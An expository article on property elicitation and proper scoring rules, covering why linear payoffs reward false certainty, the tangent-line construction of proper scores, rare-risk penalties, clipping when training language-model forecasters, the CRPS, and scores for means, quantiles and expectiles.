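# Property Elicitation: Designing Payoffs for Honest Forecasts from Experts and AI Systems

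## Why payment can distort a forecast

Property elicitation, a field that draws on statistics and economics, studies how to pay for a forecast so that an honest answer earns the forecaster the most. The forecaster may be a meteorologist, a bank reporting on its own risks, or a computer program. The payer wants to know something the forecaster believes about an uncertain outcome, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only one day in twenty. Researchers work out which of these quantities a payment can elicit honestly and what form the payment must take. They have also proved that some quantities can't be elicited honestly by any payment.

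A forecaster holds a belief p, which is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and states a report r. After an outcome y occurs, the questioner pays the forecaster S(r, y) under a rule that both knew beforehand. The function S is called the score, or scoring rule, and a higher score is better. The questioner cannot observe p, so the payment can depend only on the report and the outcome.

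When choosing r, the forecaster does not yet know y, and so has to weigh the possible payments against each other. The expected payoff of a report is the average of those payments, each weighted by the probability that the forecaster gives to the outcome in question:

expected payoff of r = sum over all outcomes y of p(y) × S(r, y).

A report is truthful if it matches p, or matches the feature of p that the questioner asked about. Paying for forecasts produces truthful reports when the truthful report has the highest expected payoff, but under many payoffs that look sensible, a different report has the highest expected payoff.

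### A payoff that rewards false certainty

Suppose the question is whether it will rain tomorrow, with y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for a dry day. An obvious way to reward accuracy is to pay one dollar minus the distance between report and outcome, S(r, y) = 1 − |r − y|. A perfect forecast earns the full dollar and the worst possible forecast earns nothing. Now take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If it rains the payment is r, and if it stays dry the payment is 1 − r, so the expected payoff is

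0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r.

The expected payoff rises with r up to r = 1. An honest report of 0.7 earns 58 cents on average, while claiming that rain is certain earns 70 cents. A forecaster who wants to earn the most on average will therefore claim certainty.

The same thing happens with almost any other belief. If the forecaster's probability of rain is q, the expected payoff is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r, which increases with r when q is above one half and decreases when q is below it. At exactly one half, every report has the same expected payoff. Someone who thinks rain is 51% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely will both report 1, so the questioner learns only whether the forecaster's probability is above or below one half.

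*Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents* (Frongillo, 2013) describes a fictional supervisor of New York's weather stations who makes this mistake. She pays each stationmaster $50 times the probability he gave to the weather that occurred. A stationmaster who thinks rain is 20% likely can expect $34 for reporting 20% and $40 for reporting 0%. In the story, the forecasts are good until she announces the formula. Nearly all of them then become 0% or 100%, because forecasters who understand a bad payoff change their forecasts to earn more.

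Real people respond in much the same way. Palfrey and Wang (2007), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, showed 48 Princeton students the recorded moves of pairs of players in an earlier experiment and paid them to forecast each next move. A third of the students earned the linear payoff just described, and the others earned a quadratic or a logarithmic one. Quadratic and logarithmic payoffs are both proper scores, meaning that no report has a higher expected payoff than the forecaster's true belief. Students on the linear payoff often gave forecasts at or near 0 and 1, and their stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies poorly. The quadratic group is the better comparison because the experimenters did not let the logarithmic group give forecasts below 10% or above 90%.

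### A whole distribution or a single number

A single probability fully describes a belief about a yes-or-no event, but a belief about tomorrow's rainfall in inches requires a probability distribution over the possible amounts. The questioner can ask for the full distribution or just for the property they need. A property is a quantity computed from a distribution, such as its mean, its median (the value with half the probability on either side) or its variance. Anyone who has the full distribution can calculate every property later.

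Single-number forecasts persist even though the full distribution contains more information. Some decisions require a single number, as when a shop has to choose how many umbrellas to order. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists other reasons, including reporting requirements, ease of communication and tradition. There can also be too many outcomes to write down a probability for each. A knockout tournament among n teams can unfold in 2 to the power n − 1 ways, which for 64 teams is about nine billion billion.

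Asking for a single number can also be ambiguous. A forecaster told to give a "best prediction" might reasonably answer with the mean, the median or the most likely value, and these can differ widely. In Frongillo's story, the supervisor also pays a $30 bonus for a rainfall forecast within a tenth of an inch of the truth. A stationmaster maximizes the expected bonus by reporting roughly the most likely amount. That amount can be zero even when the stationmaster thinks rain is more likely than not, because the probability of rain is spread over many possible amounts. As a result, almost a third of the "100% chance of rain" forecasts in the story come with a prediction of no rainfall.

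Gneiting's simulation shows how far a mismatch can mislead the grader. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. Its long-run average is 1. The statistician knows how the prices are generated and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. The table gives their average scores, with signs flipped so that higher is better. Relative error here means the absolute error divided by the forecast.

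| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | −5.07 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Optimist | −22.73 | −4.35 | −0.87 |
| Pessimist | −7.61 | −0.96 | −19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly wins under absolute error, and the optimist wins under relative error, although both ignore the market. The statistician loses because she forecast the mean, which neither score rewards. Absolute error rewards the median, which in this process is less than half the mean. If she had known in advance that she would be scored by absolute error, she could have reported the median and averaged −0.86, well ahead of the pessimist. Gneiting concludes that a questioner should either disclose the score beforehand or name the property wanted and use a score that fits it.

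In their 2024 survey, *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, Frongillo and Waggoner write Γ(p) for the value of a property at belief p. A score S fits, or elicits, the property if, for every belief p, the report r = Γ(p) is the only one that maximises the expected score. A property is elicitable if some score elicits it. Some properties, such as the variance, are not elicitable.

### Four assumptions

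Everything so far depends on assumptions about the forecaster and the outcome that are easy to overlook.

The forecaster must have a belief, in the sense of one definite probability distribution with which to work out the averages. How the forecaster arrived at it makes no difference, and *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023), which studies payments to an analyst for a statistical study, leaves that process out of its model. Assuming that such a distribution exists is an idealisation for people. It may be a larger one for AI systems, because *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret.

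The forecaster cares only about expected payment, not risk, so they must value a coin flip for $100 exactly as much as $50 in hand. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a quadratic payoff fails for a risk-averse analyst. The truthful report has the higher expected payment but could pay as little as 43.75, so the analyst prefers a false report that carries less risk.

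The assumption also excludes any outside interest in the report or the outcome. Azrieli and colleagues give the example of a drug company that assesses its own product for a regulator. Larger payments reduce the influence of such interests. If the questioner multiplies a score by a thousand, the best report doesn't change, but every lie costs a thousand times as much. Palfrey and Wang found some evidence that outside interests make forecasts worse. In the earlier experiment, players earned money for forecasting their opponents' moves while they played, and their forecasts had no significant correlation with those moves. There was a significant correlation for students who only watched and whose pay came from a proper score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outside interests, since the players also had to think about the game.

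The formula for expected payoff assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, so the probabilities p(y) stay the same whichever r the forecaster picks. This holds for a rain forecast, but a project manager who has forecast a late delivery can slow the work down, and a published warning about a bank may start the run it warns of. If the probabilities change with r, the formula no longer describes the forecaster's choice.

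Standard payoffs assume that the questioner later observes the outcome. Azrieli and colleagues study a case where this holds only in part. A regulator wants to know the fraction θ of the population for whom a drug works. If the regulator could eventually see θ, standard payoffs would get the company to reveal its whole belief about it. Instead, the regulator tries the drug on one random person, records x = 1 if it works and x = 0 if it doesn't, and pays 1 − (μ − x)² for a report μ. The company's best report is then its mean estimate of θ, and the regulator can learn nothing beyond that. With a second trial, the regulator can elicit the variance too, but no finite number of trials is enough to elicit the median. In other cases, the questioner never sees the answer at all. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI weather reporter whose developers have no measurements of sunshine. They can ask it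 whether the sun was shining, but they can't make its reward depend directly on whether it was.

### Honest and wrong

Even if all four assumptions hold, the forecast may be inaccurate, because the expected payoff is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely will report 70% under a well-designed payoff, as intended, even in a place and season where it rains one day in five. Friedl and colleagues therefore distinguish honesty, which is reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, and show that the two can diverge.

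An honest forecast can also carry little information. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten forecasts made over a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would do best to say 30% every time, and would score −0.42 on Brier's measure (again with the sign reversed), where a perfect record scores 0. The actual forecasts scored −0.19. Both sets of forecasts could be honest, but the second came from someone who knew more about the weather.

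### Where the theory came from

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to analyse the score than the weather. He proposed penalising the squared difference between forecast and outcome. In 1956 John McCarthy tied such payoffs to convex functions. His intuition, quoted by Frongillo, was that a free look at some evidence should never lower what a forecaster expects to earn. In 1971 Leonard Savage gave the subject its classic general treatment and extended it from probabilities to expected values. In the same year Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's result. Kent Osband's 1985 dissertation, which was never published, took up properties more broadly. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*,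 later asked how to pay a forecaster of a mean for learning more as well as for telling the truth. The word "elicitable" dates from a 2008 paper by Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham. Gneiting's paper, whose journal version appeared in 2011, brought the idea to a wide audience in statistics, and also in finance, because it showed that a popular measure of bank risk was not elicitable.

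### Scores and loss functions

Machine learning uses the same functions with the sign reversed. A loss function L(r, y) measures how bad a model's output r is given the correct answer y, and setting L(r, y) = −S(r, y) turns any score into a loss. Frongillo and Waggoner call scoring rules and loss functions "the same object". Training a model usually means searching for the settings with the lowest average loss on a body of data, which are also the settings with the highest average score.

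The choice of loss therefore determines what a trained model's output estimates. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on squared loss produces an estimate of the mean outcome for each input, and training on absolute loss produces an estimate of the median. The linear payoff for the rain forecast was a constant minus the absolute loss. When the outcome can only be 0 or 1 and rain has a probability of 0.7, the median is 1, which is what the forecaster reported. A rain model trained on absolute loss would also drift towards outputs of 0 and 1, even with no money involved.

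## Payoffs that reward an honest probability

A graph makes it easier to see why the linear payoff fails. Put the forecaster's belief p that the event will happen on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected payoff on the vertical axis. For a fixed report r, the expected payoff is

p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0),

which is a straight line in p. Its height is S(r, 0) at the left edge, where the event is impossible, and S(r, 1) at the right edge, where it is certain. Every report has its own line, and a forecaster who wants to earn the most on average picks whichever line is highest above their belief. Under the linear payoff, the upper parts of the lines for reports of 0 and 1 form a V, and the line for every report in between lies below it except at the corner, where p is one half.

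### A curve and its tangents

The questioner needs a family of lines in which the line for report r is the highest one at p = r. The tangents to a curve have this property if the curve is strictly convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points passes above the curve. So the questioner can draw any strictly convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1. When the forecaster reports r, the questioner draws the tangent at r and pays its height at the right edge if the event happens, or its height at the left edge if it doesn't. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this picture as perhaps the best way to think about proper scores. The tangent has height G(r) and slope G'(r) at r, so the payoffs are

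S(r, 1) = G(r) + G'(r)(1 − r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − G'(r)r,

or, in one formula, S(r, y) = G(r) + G'(r)(y − r).

A forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected payoff of G(r) + G'(r)(p − r), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at r. Because G is strictly convex, it lies above this tangent everywhere except at r. A truthful report therefore has an expected payoff of G(p) and any other report has a lower one, so the score is strictly proper.

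The expected cost of a false report is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at p:

cost = G(p) − G(r) − G'(r)(p − r).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence.

There are no other proper scores for a yes/no event, apart from some technicalities at 0 and 1. To see why, start from any proper score and let G(p) be the expected payoff of an honest report. Since honesty is optimal, G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex, and the line for report r touches that edge at r without crossing it, so it is a tangent. If the curve has a corner, several lines touch it there without crossing it, and the questioner may use any of them. Savage gave this tangent-line form, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) made it rigorous and extended it to forecasts of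 almost any kind of outcome.

McCarthy's remark about a free look at the evidence is also a statement about convexity. If G(p) = −p(1 − p), a forecaster who thinks rain is 50% likely expects a payoff of −0.25. Suppose a look at the barometer will move that belief to 20% or 80%, with equal chances. Either belief gives an expected payoff of −0.16, so even before seeing the reading, the forecaster expects to gain 0.09 by looking.

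Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, proves that any payoff for "the event happened" that never decreases as r rises can form half of a proper score. This choice determines the other half, up to an added constant and a possible extra penalty at the extreme report. The same is true of any payoff for "it did not happen" that never increases as r rises. The linear payoff can therefore be repaired by keeping its dry-day payment of 1 − r and changing its rainy-day payment to 1 − r + ln r, plus any constant, where ln is the natural logarithm. Leaving out the constant, the expected payoff is then 1 − r + p ln r, which is highest at r = p.

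*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) proposes the same score for earthquake forecasters. Almost every day there is no earthquake, and the forecaster loses only the small probability they stated. Someone who raises their forecast from one in a million to one in ten gives up about a tenth of the normal payment. But if an earthquake comes, they lose a further 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) instead of 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million).

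### Three common scores

Most applications use one of three curves. The quadratic score, or Brier score, comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), which gives S(r, y) = −(y − r)². The expected loss from reporting r when the belief is p is (p − r)², the squared distance between them. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, examined the family of scores based on powers of the error and found that only the square is proper.

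The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln r if the event occurs and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The cost of a false report is

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

which information theorists know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A probability r can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (r, 1 − r), with length n(r) = √(r² + (1 − r)²). The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by this length, which rescales every report's arrow to length one. The expected payoff is the length of the belief's arrow times the cosine of the angle between belief and report. The forecaster maximises it by pointing the report in the same direction as the belief.

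Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely but reports 90%. Under the quadratic score, an honest report would score −(0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = −0.21 on average, and the false report scores −(0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81) = −0.25, so exaggerating lowers the average score by 0.04. Under the logarithmic score, exaggerating lowers the average from −0.611 to −0.765, a drop of about 0.154. The last row of the table gives the same calculation for a much rarer event.

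| | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve G(p) | −p(1 − p) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | n(p) |
| Payoff if the event happens | −(1 − r)² | ln r | r / n(r) |
| Payoff if it does not | −r² | ln(1 − r) | (1 − r) / n(r) |
| Cost of reporting 0.9 with belief 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| Cost of reporting 0.01 with belief 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 | 0.000041 |

### Rare risks

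Comparing losses across a row is a little misleading because the scale of each score is arbitrary, so it is safer to compare down a column. Under the quadratic score, exaggerating the chance of rain loses about 490 times as much as overstating the rare risk tenfold. The ratio is about 790 under the spherical score and only 23 under the logarithmic score.

This matters if the rare event is an accident at a chemical plant. Whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand could decide whether the plant should open. If the questioner pays $100 times the quadratic score, an expert who reports one of these figures when the other is right loses less than a cent on average. An honest report still earns the most on average, but the expert has almost no financial reason to work out which figure is right or to resist even slight outside pressure to change it. With the logarithmic score,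 also multiplied by $100, the error costs 67 cents on average.

The difference comes from how sharply each curve bends. A small error lowers the expected score by about half the second derivative G''(p) times the squared error. MacKay calls this second derivative the "penalty". It is 2 everywhere for the quadratic score, but for the logarithmic score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. The spherical score's curve bends most at p = 0.5, so MacKay suggests using that score for finely balanced questions, such as whether a coin is slightly biased.

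When a risk is small, reporting k times the true belief p lowers a forecaster's expected logarithmic score by roughly p × (k − 1 − ln k). The penalty for overstating a risk tenfold is therefore proportional to the risk, as the expected harm usually is. Under the quadratic score, the penalty is proportional to the square of the risk. The logarithmic score also treats understatement and overstatement differently. Someone who believes 0.01 and reports 0.001 loses about 0.014 in expectation, twice as much as someone who believes 0.001 and reports 0.01. Under the quadratic score, both lose 0.000081.

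### Infinite penalties and clipping

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event no chance scores minus infinity if it happens. MacKay defends this by comparing the forecaster to a gambler. Suppose a bookmaker offers even money on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A gambler who knows this makes their money grow fastest in the long run by betting 40% of it on heads at every toss, which multiplies it by 1.4 after heads and by 0.6 after tails. The logarithm of 1.4 is ln 0.7 − ln 0.5, the gambler's logarithmic score minus the bookmaker's when the coin lands heads. A forecast of zero corresponds to betting everything on the other side, and a gambler who loses that bet has no money left to bet.

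But no contract can pay minus infinity, and no training program can use it as a reward. One solution is to refuse reports of exactly 0 or 1. Another is to clip the report, moving anything outside a chosen range to the nearest end before calculating the score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scores as rewards for training a language model, and clips all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999. This limits the worst logarithmic score to about −6.9. But every report from 0 to 0.001 now gets the same score, so the clipped score is proper but no longer strictly proper, and the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish between risks below 0.001.

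The questioner could instead leave the report alone and put a floor of 0.001 under the probability of whichever outcome occurred, but this does more damage. A report of 0 then scores the same as a report of 0.001 if the event happens, and slightly higher if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 0.2% expects a score of −0.0144 from reporting honestly and −0.0138 from reporting zero. Anyone who thinks the chance is below about 0.27% expects a higher score from reporting zero than from reporting honestly. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, which describes a method for training a language model to forecast events, note that a logarithmic score with such a floor is not proper over the full range of beliefs. They use the quadratic score, which has a fixed minimum, for their main experiments.

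### Bets at every price

Another way to build proper scores makes the meaning of the chosen curve clearer. Suppose a ticket costs c dollars and pays $1 if the event happens, so it is worth buying if the event's probability is above c. The questioner asks the forecaster for a probability r and buys the ticket on the forecaster's behalf if r is above c. If the ticket is bought, the forecaster gains 1 − c dollars if the event happens and loses c dollars if it doesn't. If it isn't bought, the forecaster gets nothing. An honest report always leads to the right decision, but so does any other report on the same side of c.

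Now let there be tickets at every price between 0 and 1, with w(c) describing how many there are around price c. A report of r buys all the tickets cheaper than r, for a total profit of

∫ (y − c) w(c) dc, taken from c = 0 to c = r.

An honest forecaster gets every ticket they believe is worth more than its price, and no others. If there are some tickets in every price range, a forecaster who reports falsely either buys some that are worth less than their price or misses some that are worth more, so the score is strictly proper. Setting w(c) = 2 at every price gives the quadratic score, plus an extra dollar whenever the event happens. With this setting, a forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 also buys the tickets priced between 70 and 90 cents, each worth 70 cents on average. They overpay by an average of 10 cents on 0.4 of a ticket, for an expected loss of 4 cents.

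*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that proper scores in general have this structure. The weight w(c) is the second derivative of the curve G (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023), so the two constructions describe the same scores. The logarithmic score has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts many tickets at prices close to 0 and 1. The quadratic score has few tickets priced between 0.1 and 1 cent because that range is narrow, so it hardly penalises the error about the chemical plant.

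Real decisions often have the same form as a ticket. A doctor who treats a patient when the chance of disease exceeds 20% acts as if treating a healthy patient were a quarter as bad as missing a sick one. If everyone who uses the forecast acts at around 20%, the questioner can put most of the weight there. Buja and colleagues introduced a family of scores for this purpose, with weights of the form

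w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Buja and colleagues call it the beta family, after the probability distribution with the same shape. The logarithmic score has α = β = 0 and the quadratic score has α = β = 1. If α and β are positive, the average of the weight is α/(α + β), and larger values of α and β concentrate the weight around that point. They recommend some spread, because people seldom know exactly how bad each kind of mistake would be.

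Turtel and colleagues include two members of the family in their comparison. Beta(8, 8) puts its weight near one half, and Beta(2, 8), whose weight averages 0.2, would suit the doctor. Under Beta(2, 8), a small error around 20% reduces the expected payoff about 4,000 times as much as an equally small error around 80%. But Beta(2, 8) is a poor choice for the chemical plant, because its weight falls to zero at the bottom of the scale. At a probability of 0.001, its weight is only about 7% of that of Beta(1, 1), a rescaled quadratic score. For rarer risks the questioner needs a smaller α, as in the logarithmic score.

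An honest forecaster with a definite belief gives the same report under every strictly proper score, but the choice of weights affects which forecaster looks best when all of them are wrong. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 0.1%, and another always says 5%. The first loses less under the quadratic score (0.0004 against 0.0009), and the second loses less under the logarithmic score (0.012 against 0.041). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) stress in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however long the record is, so the score has to suit the application. They also report that, of two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic.

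The same thing happens when the forecaster is a statistical model too simple to match the true probabilities. Buja and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score's heavy weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 can make such a model perform badly at both extremes.

All of these calculations assume that the forecaster wants to maximize expected payment. For a risk-averse forecaster, *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* applies Savage's form to the utility of the payment instead of its amount.

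### More than two outcomes

A football match can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so a report is now a list of three probabilities that sum to 1. The curve G becomes a convex bowl above the set of all such lists, and each report has a plane that touches the bowl at that point. If outcome i occurs, the forecaster receives the height of that plane above the corner that represents certainty about i. The proof is the same as before, since the bowl lies on or above all of its tangent planes. Frongillo and Kash (2012) show in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that this construction works whenever the expected payoff is linear in what the forecaster privately knows, so their result also covers the design of some auctions.

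They also prove that restricting the possible beliefs widens the questioner's choice of payoffs less than one might hope. Suppose the questioner is sure that the forecaster's belief is a bell curve, and so needs a payoff to be truthful only for bell curves. Any such payoff can be extended to one that is truthful for all mixtures of bell curves, so ruling out the mixtures makes no new payoffs available.

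Once there are three or more outcomes, the quadratic score, unlike the logarithmic score, also depends on how the forecaster spread probability over the results that did not occur. MacKay imagines a match between Brazil and Ghana that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gave the actual result more probability and gets the better logarithmic score, −0.60 against −0.69. But under MacKay's version of the quadratic score, the first does slightly better, with −0.19 against −0.20. MacKay finds this rather unfair. The logarithmic score is the only proper score for three or more outcomes that depends solely on the probability of the actual result, apart from rescaling it or adding amounts that do not depend on the report.

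### A whole distribution over a number

It is harder to decide whether to ignore the other outcomes when the outcome is an amount, such as inches of rain. The logarithmic score still works if the forecaster reports a density, a curve whose height at each amount shows how likely amounts near it are. The payoff is the logarithm of the curve's height at the amount that fell. (Paying the height itself is not proper, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the peaks.) Gneiting and Raftery describe several drawbacks. Rainfall has no ordinary density, since there is a substantial chance of exactly zero. Forecasters can exploit the score if the possible outcomes are a known set of separate values. In a 2005 forecasting competition, it encouraged entrants to place tall, artificial spikes on those values. The score also gives no credit for a near miss. If one inch of rain falls, a forecaster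 who was sure of 1.1 to 1.3 inches and a forecaster who was sure of 3.1 to 3.3 inches both get minus infinity.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids these problems by turning the forecast into a series of yes/no questions. For every amount x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the rainfall will be x or less. Once the rain has fallen, each of these questions has an answer, and the CRPS adds up the quadratic scores for all of them:

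S(F, y) = −∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the actual amount y was at most x and 0 otherwise. An honest F(x) is the best report at every x, so the honest distribution is the best report overall. The score is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean, and the cost of reporting a false distribution is the squared gap between the two cumulative curves, added up over all amounts.

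Gneiting and Raftery also give an equivalent formula that is easier to calculate. Let X and X' be two independent draws from the reported distribution. The score is half the average distance between X and X', minus the average distance between X and the outcome. If one inch of rain falls, the forecast of 1.1 to 1.3 inches (every amount in the range equally likely) scores about −0.17 inches, and the forecast of 3.1 to 3.3 scores about −2.17 inches. If the forecaster names a single amount with certainty, the first term is zero and the score is minus the absolute error, so the CRPS can compare full distributions with single-number forecasts. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for quantities of this kind.

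Because the CRPS consists of quadratic scores, it also gives forecasters little reason to report the probabilities of rare events accurately. If a forecaster believes the chance of exceeding each amount between 10 and 11 inches is 0.1% but reports 1%, that part of the forecast worsens their expected score by only 0.000081 inches. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) points out that the CRPS is a mixture of bets spread evenly over all amounts and all probabilities, and that a questioner can spread them differently. Someone worried about floods could give more weight to the highest amounts.

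Reweighting has limits, though. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses a 2019 theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb, which shows that for any proper score and any true distribution, some forecast with the wrong behaviour in the far tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the truth. With the CRPS, for example, mixing one part in a million of a distribution with much more frequent extremes into the true one barely changes the score, even though far enough out nearly all of the reported probability then comes from the added distribution. The theorem applies to one score at a time, so that particular forecast may still score clearly worse than the truth under a different proper score.

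## Payoffs for a mean, a quantile or a choice from a list

In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist narrowly beat the true mean on absolute error, and the optimist beat it on relative error. Both results occur because the asset price has a lopsided distribution. The price is below that day's mean on about 68% of days, and a few very high prices pull the mean up. Moving a forecast slightly below the mean therefore reduces the absolute error on most days. A forecast near zero is lower than ideal, but in this simulation its average absolute error is still slightly smaller than the mean's.

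Relative error divides each miss by the forecast, so a high forecast makes every miss look smaller. The best report is 2.366 times the mean, and it would have averaged −0.75. Percentage error divides by the outcome instead. It encourages low forecasts because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. In the simulation, a forecaster who reports one ten-billionth every day averages −1.00 on this measure, and the statistician averages about −258,000. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses and other organisations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error.

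The effect doesn't require a volatile market. Suppose a shop thinks that tomorrow's demand for umbrellas is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 100. Its best report is 55 under squared or absolute error, 71 under relative error and 32 under percentage error. Each number is an honest report of a different feature of the shop's belief.

### The mean

Squared error elicits the mean because the expected payoff splits into two parts. If μ is the mean of the forecaster's belief, then

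expected value of −(r − y)² = −(r − μ)² − variance.

The forecaster has no control over the variance, and the other part is highest at r = μ.

The tangent construction for yes/no events gives all the other payoffs for a mean. The questioner draws a strictly convex curve G over every value that the quantity can take, and pays

S(r, y) = G(r) + G'(r)(y − r).

For a fixed report r, this payoff is a straight line in y, so its expected value depends on the belief only through the mean μ. The expected value is the height at μ of the tangent drawn at r, which is greatest when r = μ. Savage showed that, under mild smoothness conditions, every payoff that elicits a mean has this form, up to an added term that depends only on the outcome. Statisticians call payoffs of this form Bregman scores. They also elicit probabilities, because a probability is the mean of an outcome that counts as 1 if the event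 happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The curve G(r) = r² gives squared error. Savage also proved that squared error is the only Bregman score, up to scale, that depends solely on the difference between report and outcome. For a quantity that is always positive, G(r) = −ln r gives a score that depends only on their ratio:

S(r, y) = −(y/r − ln(y/r) − 1).

Under this score, which economists call QLIKE, a forecast of 20 sales when there are 10 gets the same penalty as a forecast of 2,000 when there are 1,000. Gneiting reports a recommendation to use it for forecasts of market volatility, because statistical tests based on it can better identify which of two forecasters is more accurate.

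### Quantiles

The shop may not want to stock the average demand. Suppose that each unsold umbrella costs it 10 cents, and each umbrella it runs short costs it 90 cents in lost profit. Let F(r) be the probability that demand is r or less. One more umbrella wastes 10 cents with probability F(r) and saves 90 cents otherwise, for an expected gain of

0.9 × (1 − F(r)) − 0.1 × F(r) = 0.9 − F(r).

The shop should keep adding umbrellas until F(r) reaches 0.9. That stock level is the 90% quantile, which demand has a 90% chance of not exceeding. If demand is spread evenly from 10 to 100, the quantile is 91 umbrellas, with an expected cost of $4.05. Stocking the mean of 55 would cost $11.25 on average, and stocking 100 would cost $4.50.

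A questioner who wants a forecaster's 90% quantile can use the shop's costs as the payoff. For a general quantile α, the forecaster loses α for each unit by which the report is too low and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too high:

S(r, y) = −(1[y ≤ r] − α)(r − y),

where 1[y ≤ r] is 1 if the outcome is at most r and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5 this is half the absolute error, and it elicits the median. In finance, a quantile of a portfolio's losses is its Value at Risk.

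A quantile doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. If the top tenth of possible demand ranged from 91 to 1,000 umbrellas instead of from 91 to 100, the mean would rise from 55 to 100, but the 90% quantile would still be 91.

The questioner can also replace r − y with g(r) − g(y), where g is any strictly increasing function. This works because applying g to the outcome changes its quantiles in the same way. If 91 is the 90% quantile of demand, then ln 91 is the 90% quantile of the logarithm of demand. Means don't generally have this property. Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) showed that, under some regularity conditions, no other scores work for quantiles. In *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) add that the original version, with r − y, is essentially the only one whose loss function is convex in the report, which makes it easier to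 minimise in training.

### Expectiles and weighted errors

If the shop's costs grew with the square of each miss, with the same weights of 0.1 and 0.9, its best report would be the 90% expectile, which is 77.5 umbrellas. Demand is nine times as likely to fall below the 90% quantile as above it, whereas the expected amount by which demand falls below the 90% expectile is nine times the expected amount by which demand exceeds the expectile. Unlike the quantile, the expectile depends on how far the tail extends, and stretching the top tenth to 1,000 umbrellas raises it to about 310. The 50% expectile is the mean. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) considers expectiles as an alternative to Value at Risk for measuring financial risk.

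Ratios of two expected values are also elicitable, and questioners sometimes elicit one by accident. Suppose the shop multiplies each squared error by that day's demand because busy days matter more. The best report is then

(expected value of y²) / (expected value of y),

which is 67.3 umbrellas. This is the average demand on the day that a typical customer visits, since busy days have more customers. It is a reasonable quantity to ask about, but it isn't the mean. Squared relative error, (r − y)²/r², elicits the same ratio.

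Gneiting proves that if a score elicits some property of the forecaster's distribution, multiplying the score by a weight w(y) makes it elicit the same property of a reweighted distribution. The reweighted distribution is the forecaster's probabilities multiplied by w(y) and rescaled to sum to 1. Percentage error is absolute error multiplied by 1/y, so it elicits the median of a distribution tilted towards small outcomes. Relative error is another score for the median multiplied by y, so it elicits the median of a distribution tilted towards large outcomes. A questioner who wants to change the payoff's emphasis without changing the best report should vary the curve G or the function g instead.

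### Identification functions

Every property so far has an identification function V(r, y) of the report r and the outcome y. Its expected value is zero exactly when the report is correct. For the mean, the function is r − y, since the expected error is zero only if the report equals the mean. For each function in the table, the expected value is positive when the report is too high and negative when it is too low.

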